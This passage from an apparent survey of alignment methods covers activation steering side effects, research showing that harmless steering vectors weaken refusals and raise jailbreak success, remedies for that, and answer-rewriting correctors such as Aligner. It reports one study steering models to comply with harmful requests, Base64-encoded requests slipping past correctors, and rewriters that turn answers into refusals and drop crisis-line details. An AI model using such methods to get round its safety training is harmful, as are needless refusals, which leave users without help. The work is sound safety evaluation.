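*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on a much larger scale. Its test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One of its 15 measures rates how clearly the model expresses a target concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

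No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing greater side effects on average. The strongest competitor, A-PSR, raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the larger model but worsened the eleven side-effect scores by an average of 12% of their range.

Averaging eleven different measures requires judging how much each one matters, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. With more than 99.8% of the sets, no other method beat prompting on both counts for either model. That share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger when a few measures carried most of the weight. A company that cares about one particular ability might therefore find a better method than prompting.

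Two features of the experiment favour prompting. First, the targets were concepts to mention, such as a topic, and an instruction to mention something is easy for a model to follow. It may be harder to prompt a model out of sycophancy. Second, most methods steered only layer 20 in both models. That layer is near the middle of Gemma-2-9B but more than three quarters of the way through Gemma-2-2B, later than any layer Raj selected, so the result for the larger model is more convincing. SteerScope also doesn't measure speed or computing, where steering has a small advantage over long prompts.

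### Fine-tuning and other languages

Activation steering does better when compared with training. SteerScope includes full supervised fine-tuning, its lighter variant LoRA, and DiffMean, which subtracts the average activation for negative examples from the average for positive ones. With paired examples, DiffMean uses the same arithmetic as CAA, but the two methods take their activations from different tokens. Yang and colleagues didn't test CAA itself.

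Results are for Gemma-2-9B unless otherwise noted. Relevance is scored from 0 to 2. The last two columns show how much of its improvement in English each method kept in the other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish). That improvement combines concept expression, relevance and fluency.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Effect kept, 9B | Effect kept, 2B |
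|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 95% | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 96% | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 76% | 57% |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 88% | 46% |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 94% | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 83% | 68% |

On the larger model, A-PSR achieved a much bigger gain than LoRA, with about the same loss of relevance in English and a smaller loss in the other languages. Full fine-tuning did worse than both, though Yang and colleagues had the resources to test it on only 15 concepts on this model, compared with 50 for the other methods. On the smaller model, A-PSR had a larger gain than LoRA (1.31 compared with 1.08) but also a larger loss of relevance (0.48 compared with 0.30).

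Some of the lost relevance is a target cost in the sense used earlier. The training examples came from a model told to include the concept even if that made the answer less coherent, so a method that imitated them perfectly would also stray from the question. Comparing methods is therefore more informative than looking at the size of any one loss.

Switching from English to other languages usually hurt the answer's relevance and fluency more than its expression of the target concept. On the larger model, DiffMean expressed the concept at least as strongly in the four other languages as in English, but reduced relevance nearly twice as much as it did in English. On the smaller model, 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect reduced relevance more outside English, and 9 reduced fluency more. A company that tuned its steering in English could see the intended behaviour in Korean and miss that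 the answers had become less relevant to the question.

### Ways to reduce the damage

In SteerScope, methods that learn their intervention generally had better trade-offs than methods that calculate a direction from averages, such as DiffMean. A-PSR trains a small component to reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. The model's weights stay frozen, but each concept needs its own training run, which offsets part of the saving from not retraining the model.

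These methods can still need less data than fine-tuning. With 24 examples per concept, A-PSR raised Gemma-2-9B's combined score (on a scale of 0 to 2) by 0.91, while DiffMean raised it by 0.21 and LoRA by 0.09. Prompting needed no examples and raised the score by 1.06.

Weak steering sometimes improves unrelated abilities. Yang and colleagues found that some concepts raised the smaller model's MMLU score at low strength, and that reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Similarly, Panickssery and colleagues found that adding the survival-instinct vector raised MMLU from 63% to 65%, while subtracting it lowered the score to 59%. For four of the five behaviours in the earlier table, the direction a developer would want is the one that lowered the score. Low strength may therefore keep the damage small, but developers can't count on a gain.

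Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, a different group from the one behind *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, keep the amount of steering fixed and search for the least harmful way to achieve it. Their method, COAST, first scales the activation $h$ and the steering direction $d$ to length one. It then looks for a new activation $x$, also of length one, that minimises

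$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[(g \cdot (x-h))^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d \cdot x = b.$$

Here $g$ is an activation from ordinary text, $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over many such activations, and $b$ is the required amount of steering. The formula penalises changes along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The program then rescales the steered activation to its original length.

The method has a real choice of where to move $h$ only in three or more dimensions. Suppose $h = (0, 1, 0)$, $d = (1, 0, 0)$ and $b = 0.6$, and ordinary activations are split equally between $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. Turning $h$ straight towards $d$ gives $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, with a damage score of 0.085. Moving $h$ to about $(0.6, 0.74, -0.3)$ steers it by the same amount but lowers the score to 0.041, because the change in the third coordinate offsets most of the disturbance to $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$.

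Nguyen and colleagues tested this on four models by steering them to comply with harmful requests, which makes success easy to count. At the same rate of success, models steered with COAST scored up to 20 points higher on general tests than models steered with ActAdd, which simply adds a vector. COAST slowed the models by 0.9 to 4.0%. The damage score also closely tracked the loss of accuracy in one model, but this is unsurprising because both rise with steering strength.

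Most of the improvement seems to come from keeping the activation's length constant. Slerp, an older technique, does this by rotating the activation directly towards the target, and its results were very close to COAST's. The table gives averages over the full range of steering strengths.

| Model | Success: Slerp / COAST | Accuracy on six tests: Slerp / COAST | GSM8K: Slerp / COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
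| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% / 52.1% | 66.0% / 65.7% | 67.7% / 68.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% / 54.8% | 60.1% / 60.4% | 60.3% / 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% / 6.9% | 71.4% / 71.4% | 61.7% / 62.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% / 19.5% | 71.9% / 72.2% | 83.4% / 85.2% |

COAST did better on GSM8K in all four models, which would be useful given how much math performance fell in Raj's experiments. But the shortened test has only 100 problems, and the largest difference is about two of them. Slerp needs no search and no sample of ordinary activations, so a developer could reasonably try it first.

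## How activation steering changes refusals and jailbreak resistance

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can make it less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models to refuse fewer harmless requests (compliance steering) or to write answers in JSON, both goals a developer might well have. In all three models, both kinds of steering raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

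### Harmless goals, weaker refusals

Xiong and colleagues built the compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a compliant reply and a refusal. They built the JSON vector from 400 instructions with and without a request for JSON. They then tested the steered models on HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. Even without a jailbreak, compliance steering raised attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised it on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%.

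The next table sets the benefit of each kind of steering beside its effect on refusals of harmful requests from another test, SorryBench.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, compliance steering | Harmful requests refused, compliance steering | Valid JSON, JSON steering | Harmful requests refused, JSON steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 9% → 6% | 90% → 83% | 61% → 74% | 90% → 86% |
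| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2% → 0% | 86% → 30% | 63% → 69% | 86% → 83% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 18% → 1% | 90% → 68% | 69% → 81% | 90% → 85% |

Llama-3 refused only two of 100 harmless requests before steering, so compliance steering had almost nothing to improve, yet it lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 56 percentage points. JSON steering offered a much better trade-off. The size of these losses depends on which classifier is used to count refusals. A second classifier labeled only 25% of Llama-3's responses to harmful requests as refusals before compliance steering and 11% after it.

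The compliance results may also overstate the danger. According to the paper's appendix, Xiong and colleagues looked for a steering strength that kept answers good and refusals low, but they measured refusals on harmful questions. A developer who tuned the strength on harmless questions might choose a weaker setting.

Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. One automated attack succeeded on 77% of the HarmBench requests with unsteered Llama-2, 95% with compliance steering and 89% with JSON steering. Another attack succeeded on 20% without steering, 34% with compliance steering and 26% with JSON steering. The second test used only 50 requests, so its increases are only seven and three requests, and the JSON increase could easily be chance.

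Replacing steering with fine-tuning would not necessarily avoid the problem, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode safety, as it did in the specialist models that AlignBeam was built to protect.

### Why a harmless direction affects refusals

One possible explanation is that steering weakens refusals by changing how an answer begins. Safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, so a vector that makes "Sure" or an opening bracket more likely could prevent the model from starting a refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed token probabilities most at the start of an answer, especially for harmful requests, which is consistent with this explanation.

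Another explanation is that a steering vector may point partly opposite to the model's refusal direction, which would make the model refuse less, whatever the vector was meant to do. The refusal direction is the model's average activation for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones, and adding it makes the model refuse more.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested steering on six models with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Depending on the behaviour being steered, attack success rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. Vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness pointed away from the refusal direction and generally made jailbreaks easier. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed towards the refusal direction and made jailbreaks harder, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. Under one kind of jailbreak, overlap with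 the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on attack success in five of the six models, although the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship.

A correlation can't show that the overlap causes the damage, so the researchers tested this by removing the overlap from the steering vector. For example, if the refusal direction is (0, 1) and the steering vector is (3, −1), the edited vector is (3, 0). Removing the overlap reduced the average change in attack success by only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. Either refusal also depends on other directions, or later layers restore some of what the edit removed.

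In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, two of the same researchers, Li and Kasneci (2026), looked for a better direction to remove by learning one for each steering vector. The training aimed to make refusal words at least as likely on harmful requests as they are without steering, while preserving the intended behaviour and not adding refusals of harmless requests. Steering raised average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the standard refusal direction lowered it only to 33.6%, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 15.7%.

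The program looked for refusal words in only the first four tokens of each answer. Its success suggests that much of the damage happens there, and that the two explanations describe one process in which the vector disturbs activations that affect whether the answer opens with a refusal. But it doesn't prove that the original vector contained a separate harmful part. The corrected vector made Qwen safer than it was with no steering, so the correction apparently added protection as well as removing harm. This is possible because removing a direction can give a vector a new component. For example, removing the direction (0.5, −0.87) from the vector (1, 0) leaves about (0.75, 0.43), which has a nonzero second coordinate.

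Some of the other evidence doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. Xiong and colleagues plotted Llama-3's activations in two dimensions and found that compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful requests into the harmless region, while JSON steering moved 58.2%. But compliance steering reduced the model's refusals on SorryBench by 56 points and JSON steering reduced them by 3, so position on this plot is a poor predictor of how much steering reduces refusals.

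### Side effects across 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction is a poor predictor of its effect on refusal. In three versions of the analysis on Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between the two was 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24. A small overlap is therefore not a good reason for a developer to skip safety tests.

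The conflict with *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* may come from what each study measured. That study counted successful jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues had a judge model rate answers to a range of prompts, including borderline requests but no jailbreaks. The overlap check also failed on a small model in both studies, so it might be more informative in larger models.

Refusal was one of 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues measured in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They arranged the results in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they measured. For each row, they steered the model at five strengths and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The judge rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. Each entry is the average slope of the column behaviour's rating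 against steering strength.

In each model, 47 to 52 behaviours responded reliably to their own vectors. Steering one of them significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, and 33% to 50% of the pairs tested showed an effect. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which many vectors made answers more elaborate or more terse. On the Gemma models, effects on safety behaviours mostly fell outside this pattern, so a developer couldn't detect them by watching the length and detail of answers.

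Steering one behavior often affected a second differently than steering the second affected the first. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so no similarity score can predict both effects correctly when they differ. The best such score explained at most 23% of the variation.

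Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for the steered behaviour. The matrix $W$ estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear in the activations a few layers later, and $r_j$ is a probe that detects behaviour $j$ from those activations. Fitting $W$ and the probes requires 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model, all generated without steering.

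Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. However, those pairs included only 18 to 23% of the largest real effects. The forecast can suggest which behaviours to test first, but a developer who tested only those would miss most of the largest side effects. Measuring the whole matrix took about 128,000 answers per model and roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours, based on the paper's running times.

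### Where the safety studies agree

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) also found widespread side effects with *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used five steering methods on three models to reduce hallucination, reduce bias and, as a test of robustness, stop the models from refusing. They measured the results on 18 datasets.

Even steering to reduce hallucination, a harmless goal, can make a model less safe. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to contradict its source text less often left it partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements. Steering for the same goal shifted Llama's political answers to the right and Gemma-2-2B's to the left. Across the benchmark, social behaviours such as sycophancy worsened most. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, though these scores again came mainly from multiple-choice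 tests.

All these studies found that steering can unintentionally weaken safety, and that the effect depends heavily on the model and the behaviour. Their explanations differ. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that models store many concepts in overlapping sets of numbers, so changing one disturbs others, but they don't expect one explanation to fit every model.

The studies also differ in which tests revealed the loss of safety. Xiong and colleagues found large losses on plain harmful requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering to reduce over-refusal preserved general abilities and the refusal of harmful requests, but substantially increased vulnerability to jailbreaks. Testing only plain requests would have missed that increase.

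### What the remedies restore

The simplest remedy is to include refusals in the examples. Xiong and colleagues built a new compliance vector from 50 harmless requests with compliant replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. The table compares this vector with Li and Kasneci's learned correction and with supervised transcoder replacement (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *STR*). *STR* and *From Curiosity to Caution* come from different groups. Goals and harmful requests differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

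| Remedy | Model and test | Attack success, no steering | Steering | Steering with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the examples | Llama-3-8B, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Refusals in the examples | Llama-3-8B, jailbreak | 73% | 93% | 76% |
| Learned correction | Qwen2.5-7B, average of several attacks | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Learned correction | Qwen2.5-14B, same | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
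| Learned correction | Llama-3.1-8B, same | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| Transcoder replacement | Gemma-3-4B, plain requests | 11.4% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Transcoder replacement | Llama-3.1-8B, same | 17.2% | 25.8% | 14.4% |
| Transcoder replacement | Gemma-3-12B, same | 10.9% | 32.8% | 12.3% |

Adding refusals to the examples reversed nearly all the damage on plain requests and most of it under the jailbreak. It requires no extra computation per answer. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 1%, still below the unsteered model's 2%. But Xiong and colleagues tried it on only one model, which resisted that jailbreak poorly even without steering.

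The learned correction also adds no time per answer, because the developer corrects the vector before using it. But each vector needs its own optimisation run, with sample prompts for safety, over-refusal and the intended behaviour. The correction remained effective against attacks that Li and Kasneci left out of training, and they report little loss of the intended effect and little added over-refusal.

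Transcoder replacement changes the model itself. Yu and colleagues replace one block of computation at the steered layer with a much wider network that uses only a few of its features at a time. They train this network to respond to steering, to keep refusing harmful requests while steered, and to behave like the original when steering is off. The developer then builds an ordinary steering vector inside the network.

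With CAA vectors for corrigibility, this removed more than 90% of the increase in attack success on the two Gemma models and left Llama safer than it was without steering. The corrigibility score fell by about a point on two models and rose by nearly three on the other. However, the method reintroduces training. For Llama, the replacement has 131,072 features, each connected to 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, for a total of about 1.07 billion new weights. The main results include no jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests or tests of general ability, so they don't show whether this training has its own alignment tax.

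Yu and colleagues also tested OPIUM, which trains the steering vector to protect safety without changing the model. On Llama, it kept attack success at 17.4%, almost the unsteered rate. Attack success was still 38.9% on the smaller Gemma model and 26.3% on the larger one.

Conditional steering uses the same model and steering vector but steers only some requests. The program compares a prompt's activations with a stored vector and steers only if they are similar enough, which adds very little computation. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop refusing, conditional steering kept the full effect of unrestricted steering. It also reduced side effects to about the level they got by rejecting any setting that noticeably changed ordinary answers. Unrestricted steering often had more than twice the side effects of those filtered settings.

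The condition worked less well for bias, because the prompts resembled the ordinary ones used for calibration and the program steered when it shouldn't have. It also failed to prevent the partial jailbreak of Llama under hallucination steering. For compliance steering, a developer could apply the vector only to requests that look harmless. Xiong and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the unsteered activations to separate harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy, so this might work well on plain requests. But if a disguised request passed as harmless, the vector would still weaken the model's refusals.

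Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model before release, both with and without automated attacks, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the steered layers change. Testing doesn't restore safety, but a developer can use the results to decide whether to weaken the steering or remove it. The tests need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 10% to 15%, a developer would need about 680 requests for each version of the model, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same requests. HarmBench has 400 requests and JailbreakBench has 100.

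## Rewriting answers with a second model

A developer can have a second model rewrite the first model's finished answers. This works even without access to the first model's weights or token probabilities, as with GPT-4. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models as correctors. In their tests, answers from eleven chat models became more helpful and less harmful on average, and scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose slightly. But each answer takes longer, and an average can rise even if the corrector spoils some correct answers.

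### Learning to correct

Each training example consists of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. Human annotators, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving an answer unchanged if it already met these standards. This produced about 50,000 examples, and GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrected answers.

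Training starts with examples in which the "corrected" answer is identical to the original, so the corrector learns to copy. It then moves on to the real corrections. The objective is to minimise

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid x, y_o)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_o$ the original answer and $y_c$ the corrected one. A corrector with weights $\phi$ turns $y_o$ into $y_c$ with probability $\mu_\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training examples. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the corrector also sees the original answer.

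The paper justifies this objective with an inequality. The frozen model and the corrector together can reach $y_c$ from any first draft, so the total probability is at least the probability of reaching it through $y_o$:

$$-\log p(y_c|x) \;\le\; -\log \mu_\phi(y_c|x,y_o) \;-\; \log p_{\text{ref}}(y_o|x).$$

Training lowers the first term on the right, and the second doesn't depend on the corrector. However, the guarantee is very weak. If the frozen model gives each token of a 100-token draft a probability of 50%, it generates that exact draft about once in $10^{30}$ tries. Even a perfect corrector is then guaranteed only to produce $y_c$ at least that often, so the evidence for Aligner has to come from its experiments.

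Ji and colleagues argue that a small model is enough because the corrector only has to improve an answer, not work one out. For example, when a parent complained that their daughter had watched YouTube after being told not to, Alpaca-7B recommended taking away her tablet. The 7-billion-parameter corrector suggested talking to her about the rules and letting her earn the tablet back, a change that takes little knowledge beyond what is in the draft. Unlike best-of-N, rewriting can also produce answers that the frozen model would almost never give, so its main limit is the corrector's ability rather than the base model's coverage.

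### Gains in helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each original answer with its corrected version, and human annotators then checked GPT-4's judgments. The scores below are all for the 7B corrector. They are wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, so 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 ties would give +20. The BeaverTails and HarmfulQA datasets contain risky questions.

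| Frozen model | Helpfulness: BeaverTails / HarmfulQA | Harmlessness: BeaverTails / HarmfulQA | Honesty: TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6 / +16.3 | +25.8 / +28.0 | −1.2 |
| Claude 2 | +58.4 / +69.4 | +30.3 / +42.1 | +2.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9 / +38.2 | +47.0 / +70.7 | +11.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | +19.9 / −5.7 | +7.4 / +22.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | +5.2 / −6.6 | +2.4 / +4.1 | +9.1 |
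| Average of all eleven | +27.6 / +16.1 | +21.2 / +26.4 | +4.0 |

The paper reports an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% in its abstract but 21.9% in its results section. The lower figure is the average for BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, so it is the better guide to how the corrector handles risky questions. The higher figure matches the average of two other tests, one of empathy and one based on dialogue summaries.

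GPT-4 may also have favoured corrections in a style it had helped to teach. The human annotators started from GPT-4's reasoning, so their agreement is weak evidence against this. A separate double-blind comparison is stronger evidence, because people rated the 2B corrector's effect on four models about the same as GPT-4 did.

### Mathematics, coding and knowledge

Unlike most of the guided-decoding papers, *Aligner* includes tests of unrelated abilities. With the 7B corrector, scores rose by an average of 2.9% on HumanEval (coding), 1.9% on MMLU (knowledge) and 5.8% on MATH (competition mathematics). They rose for all eleven models. No scores fell with the 2B corrector either.

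These gains are hard to interpret without the original scores, which the paper doesn't give. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 2.9% is at most five of them. If the figures are relative increases, a model that improved from 4.0% to 4.5% on MATH would show a gain of 12.5%. Ji and colleagues also compared rewriting with SFT, RLHF and DPO, but only on helpfulness and harmlessness. The results therefore show no average capability loss from rewriting, but they don't show whether it preserves more ability than training does.

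A net gain can also hide damage. Let $a$ be the share of the frozen model's answers that are correct, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the corrector repairs, and $d$ the share of correct answers that it spoils. The accuracy after correction is

$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)\,r,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $r/d > a/(1-a)$. Suppose a corrector repairs 15% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of correct ones:

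| Accuracy before | Repaired, per 1,000 answers | Spoiled, per 1,000 answers | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 10 | 56.5% |
| 90% | 15 | 18 | 89.7% |
| 98% | 3 | 20 | 96.3% |

The same corrector improves a weak model and harms a strong one. Aligner's results point in this direction, since its 7B corrector raised Vicuna-13B's MATH score by 7.39% but GPT-4's by only 0.11%. A model stronger than GPT-4 would give the corrector fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to damage. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines separate rates for answers that change from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong, but Ji and colleagues report neither rate for Aligner.

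Some apparent repairs may only be changes in formatting. *The Calibration Floor* (Stav and colleagues, 2026) had models revise their own answers using two sets of prompts. With one set, revisions often got cut off before a readable final answer, so revising seemed to lower accuracy. With the other, most of the answers the scoring program couldn't read were first answers, so revising seemed to help. When both answers were readable, revision changed accuracy only a little. Aligner's gains in knowledge and mathematics could have the same explanation.

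Small correctors are also likely to miss errors in reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted mistakes partway through solutions and had models continue from them. Success rates fell by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones. Continuing a solution differs from editing a finished answer, but the result suggests that small models often fail to correct a wrong step in the text they are given.

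### Harmless answers and unfamiliar harm

Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, tested the 7B Aligner and two other correctors on answers to XSTest questions. Aligner doesn't label answers as harmful, so they counted an answer as changed if the new wording differed enough from the original. Granite-aligner, made by the researchers' own company, IBM, first checks whether an answer is harmful and rewrites it only if necessary. The last column is calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

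| Corrector | Harmful answers changed or flagged | Harmless answers changed or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aligner, 7B | 86–90% | 16–22% |
| Ethical-aligner, 7B | 99% | 97–99% |
| Granite-aligner, 2B | 78% | 2% |

About half of the answers that Aligner changed substantially were already harmless. Some of those rewrites may have been improvements, but each risked losing something useful. Deciding explicitly whether to rewrite each answer avoided nearly all of these changes but missed more of the harmful answers.

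Two examples in *Aligner* show how a rewrite can make an answer worse. A user was proud of a shelf built from odd parts, and Llama-2-70b-chat offered to help with any concerns about its stability. The 13B corrector replaced this offer with an assurance that the shelf would be sturdy, and ended with a long, confused sentence about lending an ear. Another user wanted a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 suggested "You certainly have an interesting perspective", and the 7B corrector replaced this with advice to be respectful. This second rewrite is a small coverage loss, although the judges would probably count it as a success on harmlessness.

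Correction also made the models' answers more similar in length. Before correction, Llama-2-70b-chat's answers were on average eleven times as long as Claude 2's. Afterwards, the longest average length was about three times the shortest. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length, which may have contributed to its unusually large gain in helpfulness. Ji and colleagues don't report whether the answers also became more similar in tone or vocabulary.

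A corrector can miss harm when a jailbreak puts it in an unfamiliar form. On StrongREJECT, where 0 is completely safe and 1 is maximally harmful, Aligner lowered the Llama-3-8B base model's score from 0.305 to 0.055. When Azmat and colleagues encoded the requests in Base64, which disguises text as a string of letters and digits, Aligner lowered the score only from 0.171 to 0.129. Granite-aligner left the Base64 score unchanged.

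Training did somewhat better than Aligner on plain requests for two of the three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.02 (lower is better), and IBM's Granite scored 0.025 after training and 0.079 with Aligner. The instruction-trained version of Mistral scored 0.665, much worse than the base model with Aligner, which scored 0.026.

### Computation and waiting time

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token that it reads or writes. Suppose a question has 50 tokens and both the draft and the corrected answer have 300. The corrector must read the question and the draft, then write the whole answer again, even if it changes nothing. With a 7B corrector, the computation in trillions of operations is:

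| Frozen model | Reading the question and writing the draft | Corrector reading | Corrector writing | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 49.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 19% |
| 7B | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 186% |

When the 7B corrector follows a 70B model, its writing adds a little under 10% to the computation and its reading adds 10%. When it follows a 7B model, the total nearly triples. Ji and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-chat with the 7B corrector did better than Llama-2-13b-chat, but the pair has 14 billion parameters, and the corrector also has to read the draft. A developer with that much computation could run the 13B model instead.

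The delay a corrector adds can matter more than its computation. The user sees nothing until the frozen model has finished its draft, whereas without a corrector they could start reading almost immediately. If the 70B model writes 30 tokens per second and the corrector writes 100, the first word appears after about ten seconds and the last after thirteen. Pan and colleagues call such delays a notable trade-off of methods that filter or correct finished answers. In tests by Azmat and colleagues, the 7B Aligner took about 20 seconds to rewrite a batch of 16 answers on one GPU, and the 2B Granite-aligner took 11 to 14.

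Rewriting only suspicious answers saves the second model most of the work. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a filter flagged 120 of 1,250 answers. A 4-billion-parameter model rewrote them, and 117 of the rewrites passed a second check. Each rewrite took 0.47 seconds on average, or 0.045 seconds per request averaged over all 1,250. These times exclude running the filter and generating the original answer, which must be complete before the user sees anything.

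| System | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.7% |
| Blocking flagged answers | 85.7% | 2.4% |
| Rewriting flagged answers | 95.0% | 2.4% |

By this measure, rewriting reduced harm without reducing usefulness. But a refusal counts as useful under this measure if it refers to the user's request. When Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 rewrites, 72 were refusals, averaging 61 words where the original answers had averaged 326. Some rewritten answers on subjects related to self-harm also omitted crisis-line details that were in the original. A user who needed those details could therefore receive an answer that lacked them but that the reviewers rated safe and relevant.

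### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortens the initial wait by correcting each sentence as it appears. The frozen model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the frozen model continues the answer from the result. The training objective is of the same kind as Aligner's, but the corrector also receives the answer so far.

Users waited ten times as long for the first token with Aligner as with Stream Aligner. Stream Aligner also took 20% less time per token, though this saving disappears if its answers are 25% longer. It may need more total computation than Aligner, because whenever the corrector changes a sentence, the frozen model has to process the new version before continuing. If every sentence in the earlier example changed, this would add 42 trillion operations for the 70B model, more than the 9.1 trillion that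 Aligner adds.

An early correction can improve everything that follows, which is especially useful in mathematics. An 8B corrector raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.5 points on 700 problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Stream Aligner raised accuracy by 5.8 points and DPO by 0.3, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 0.5. However, these correctors were trained on corrected mathematics, so the results don't show how correcting for safety affects mathematical accuracy.

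For ordinary and risky questions, the results depended heavily on the number of corrected sentences. The next table shows the 2B corrector's effect on Llama-2-70b-chat, again as wins minus losses.

| Correction round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63.2 | −29.2 |
| 3 | +76.1 | +9.7 |
| 6 | +51.0 | −12.0 |
| 7 | +41.2 | +36.0 |
| 8 | +27.9 | +20.0 |
| 10 | +9.9 | +22.2 |

The paper's headline figures, 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness, both come from round 7, the best round for harmlessness. In round 6, the answers were more harmful than the frozen model's. Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation and the later fall in helpfulness to excessive length. They also compare these results with Aligner's +21.3 and +7.2, but those numbers match those Ji and colleagues reported for HarmfulQA, a different set of questions.

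A second model that corrects an answer sentence by sentence also has to judge each sentence before the rest of the answer is written. A chemistry answer might become dangerous only when its fourth sentence completes a procedure, and by then the user has already read the first three.

### Letting the model correct itself

A model can also revise its own answer, which avoids training a corrector. Ji and colleagues tried this in two ways. One used the revision prompts from Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its answers according to written principles. The other, self-critique, had the model look for weaknesses in its answer before revising it. Each cell gives the change in helpfulness, then harmlessness.

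| Frozen model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
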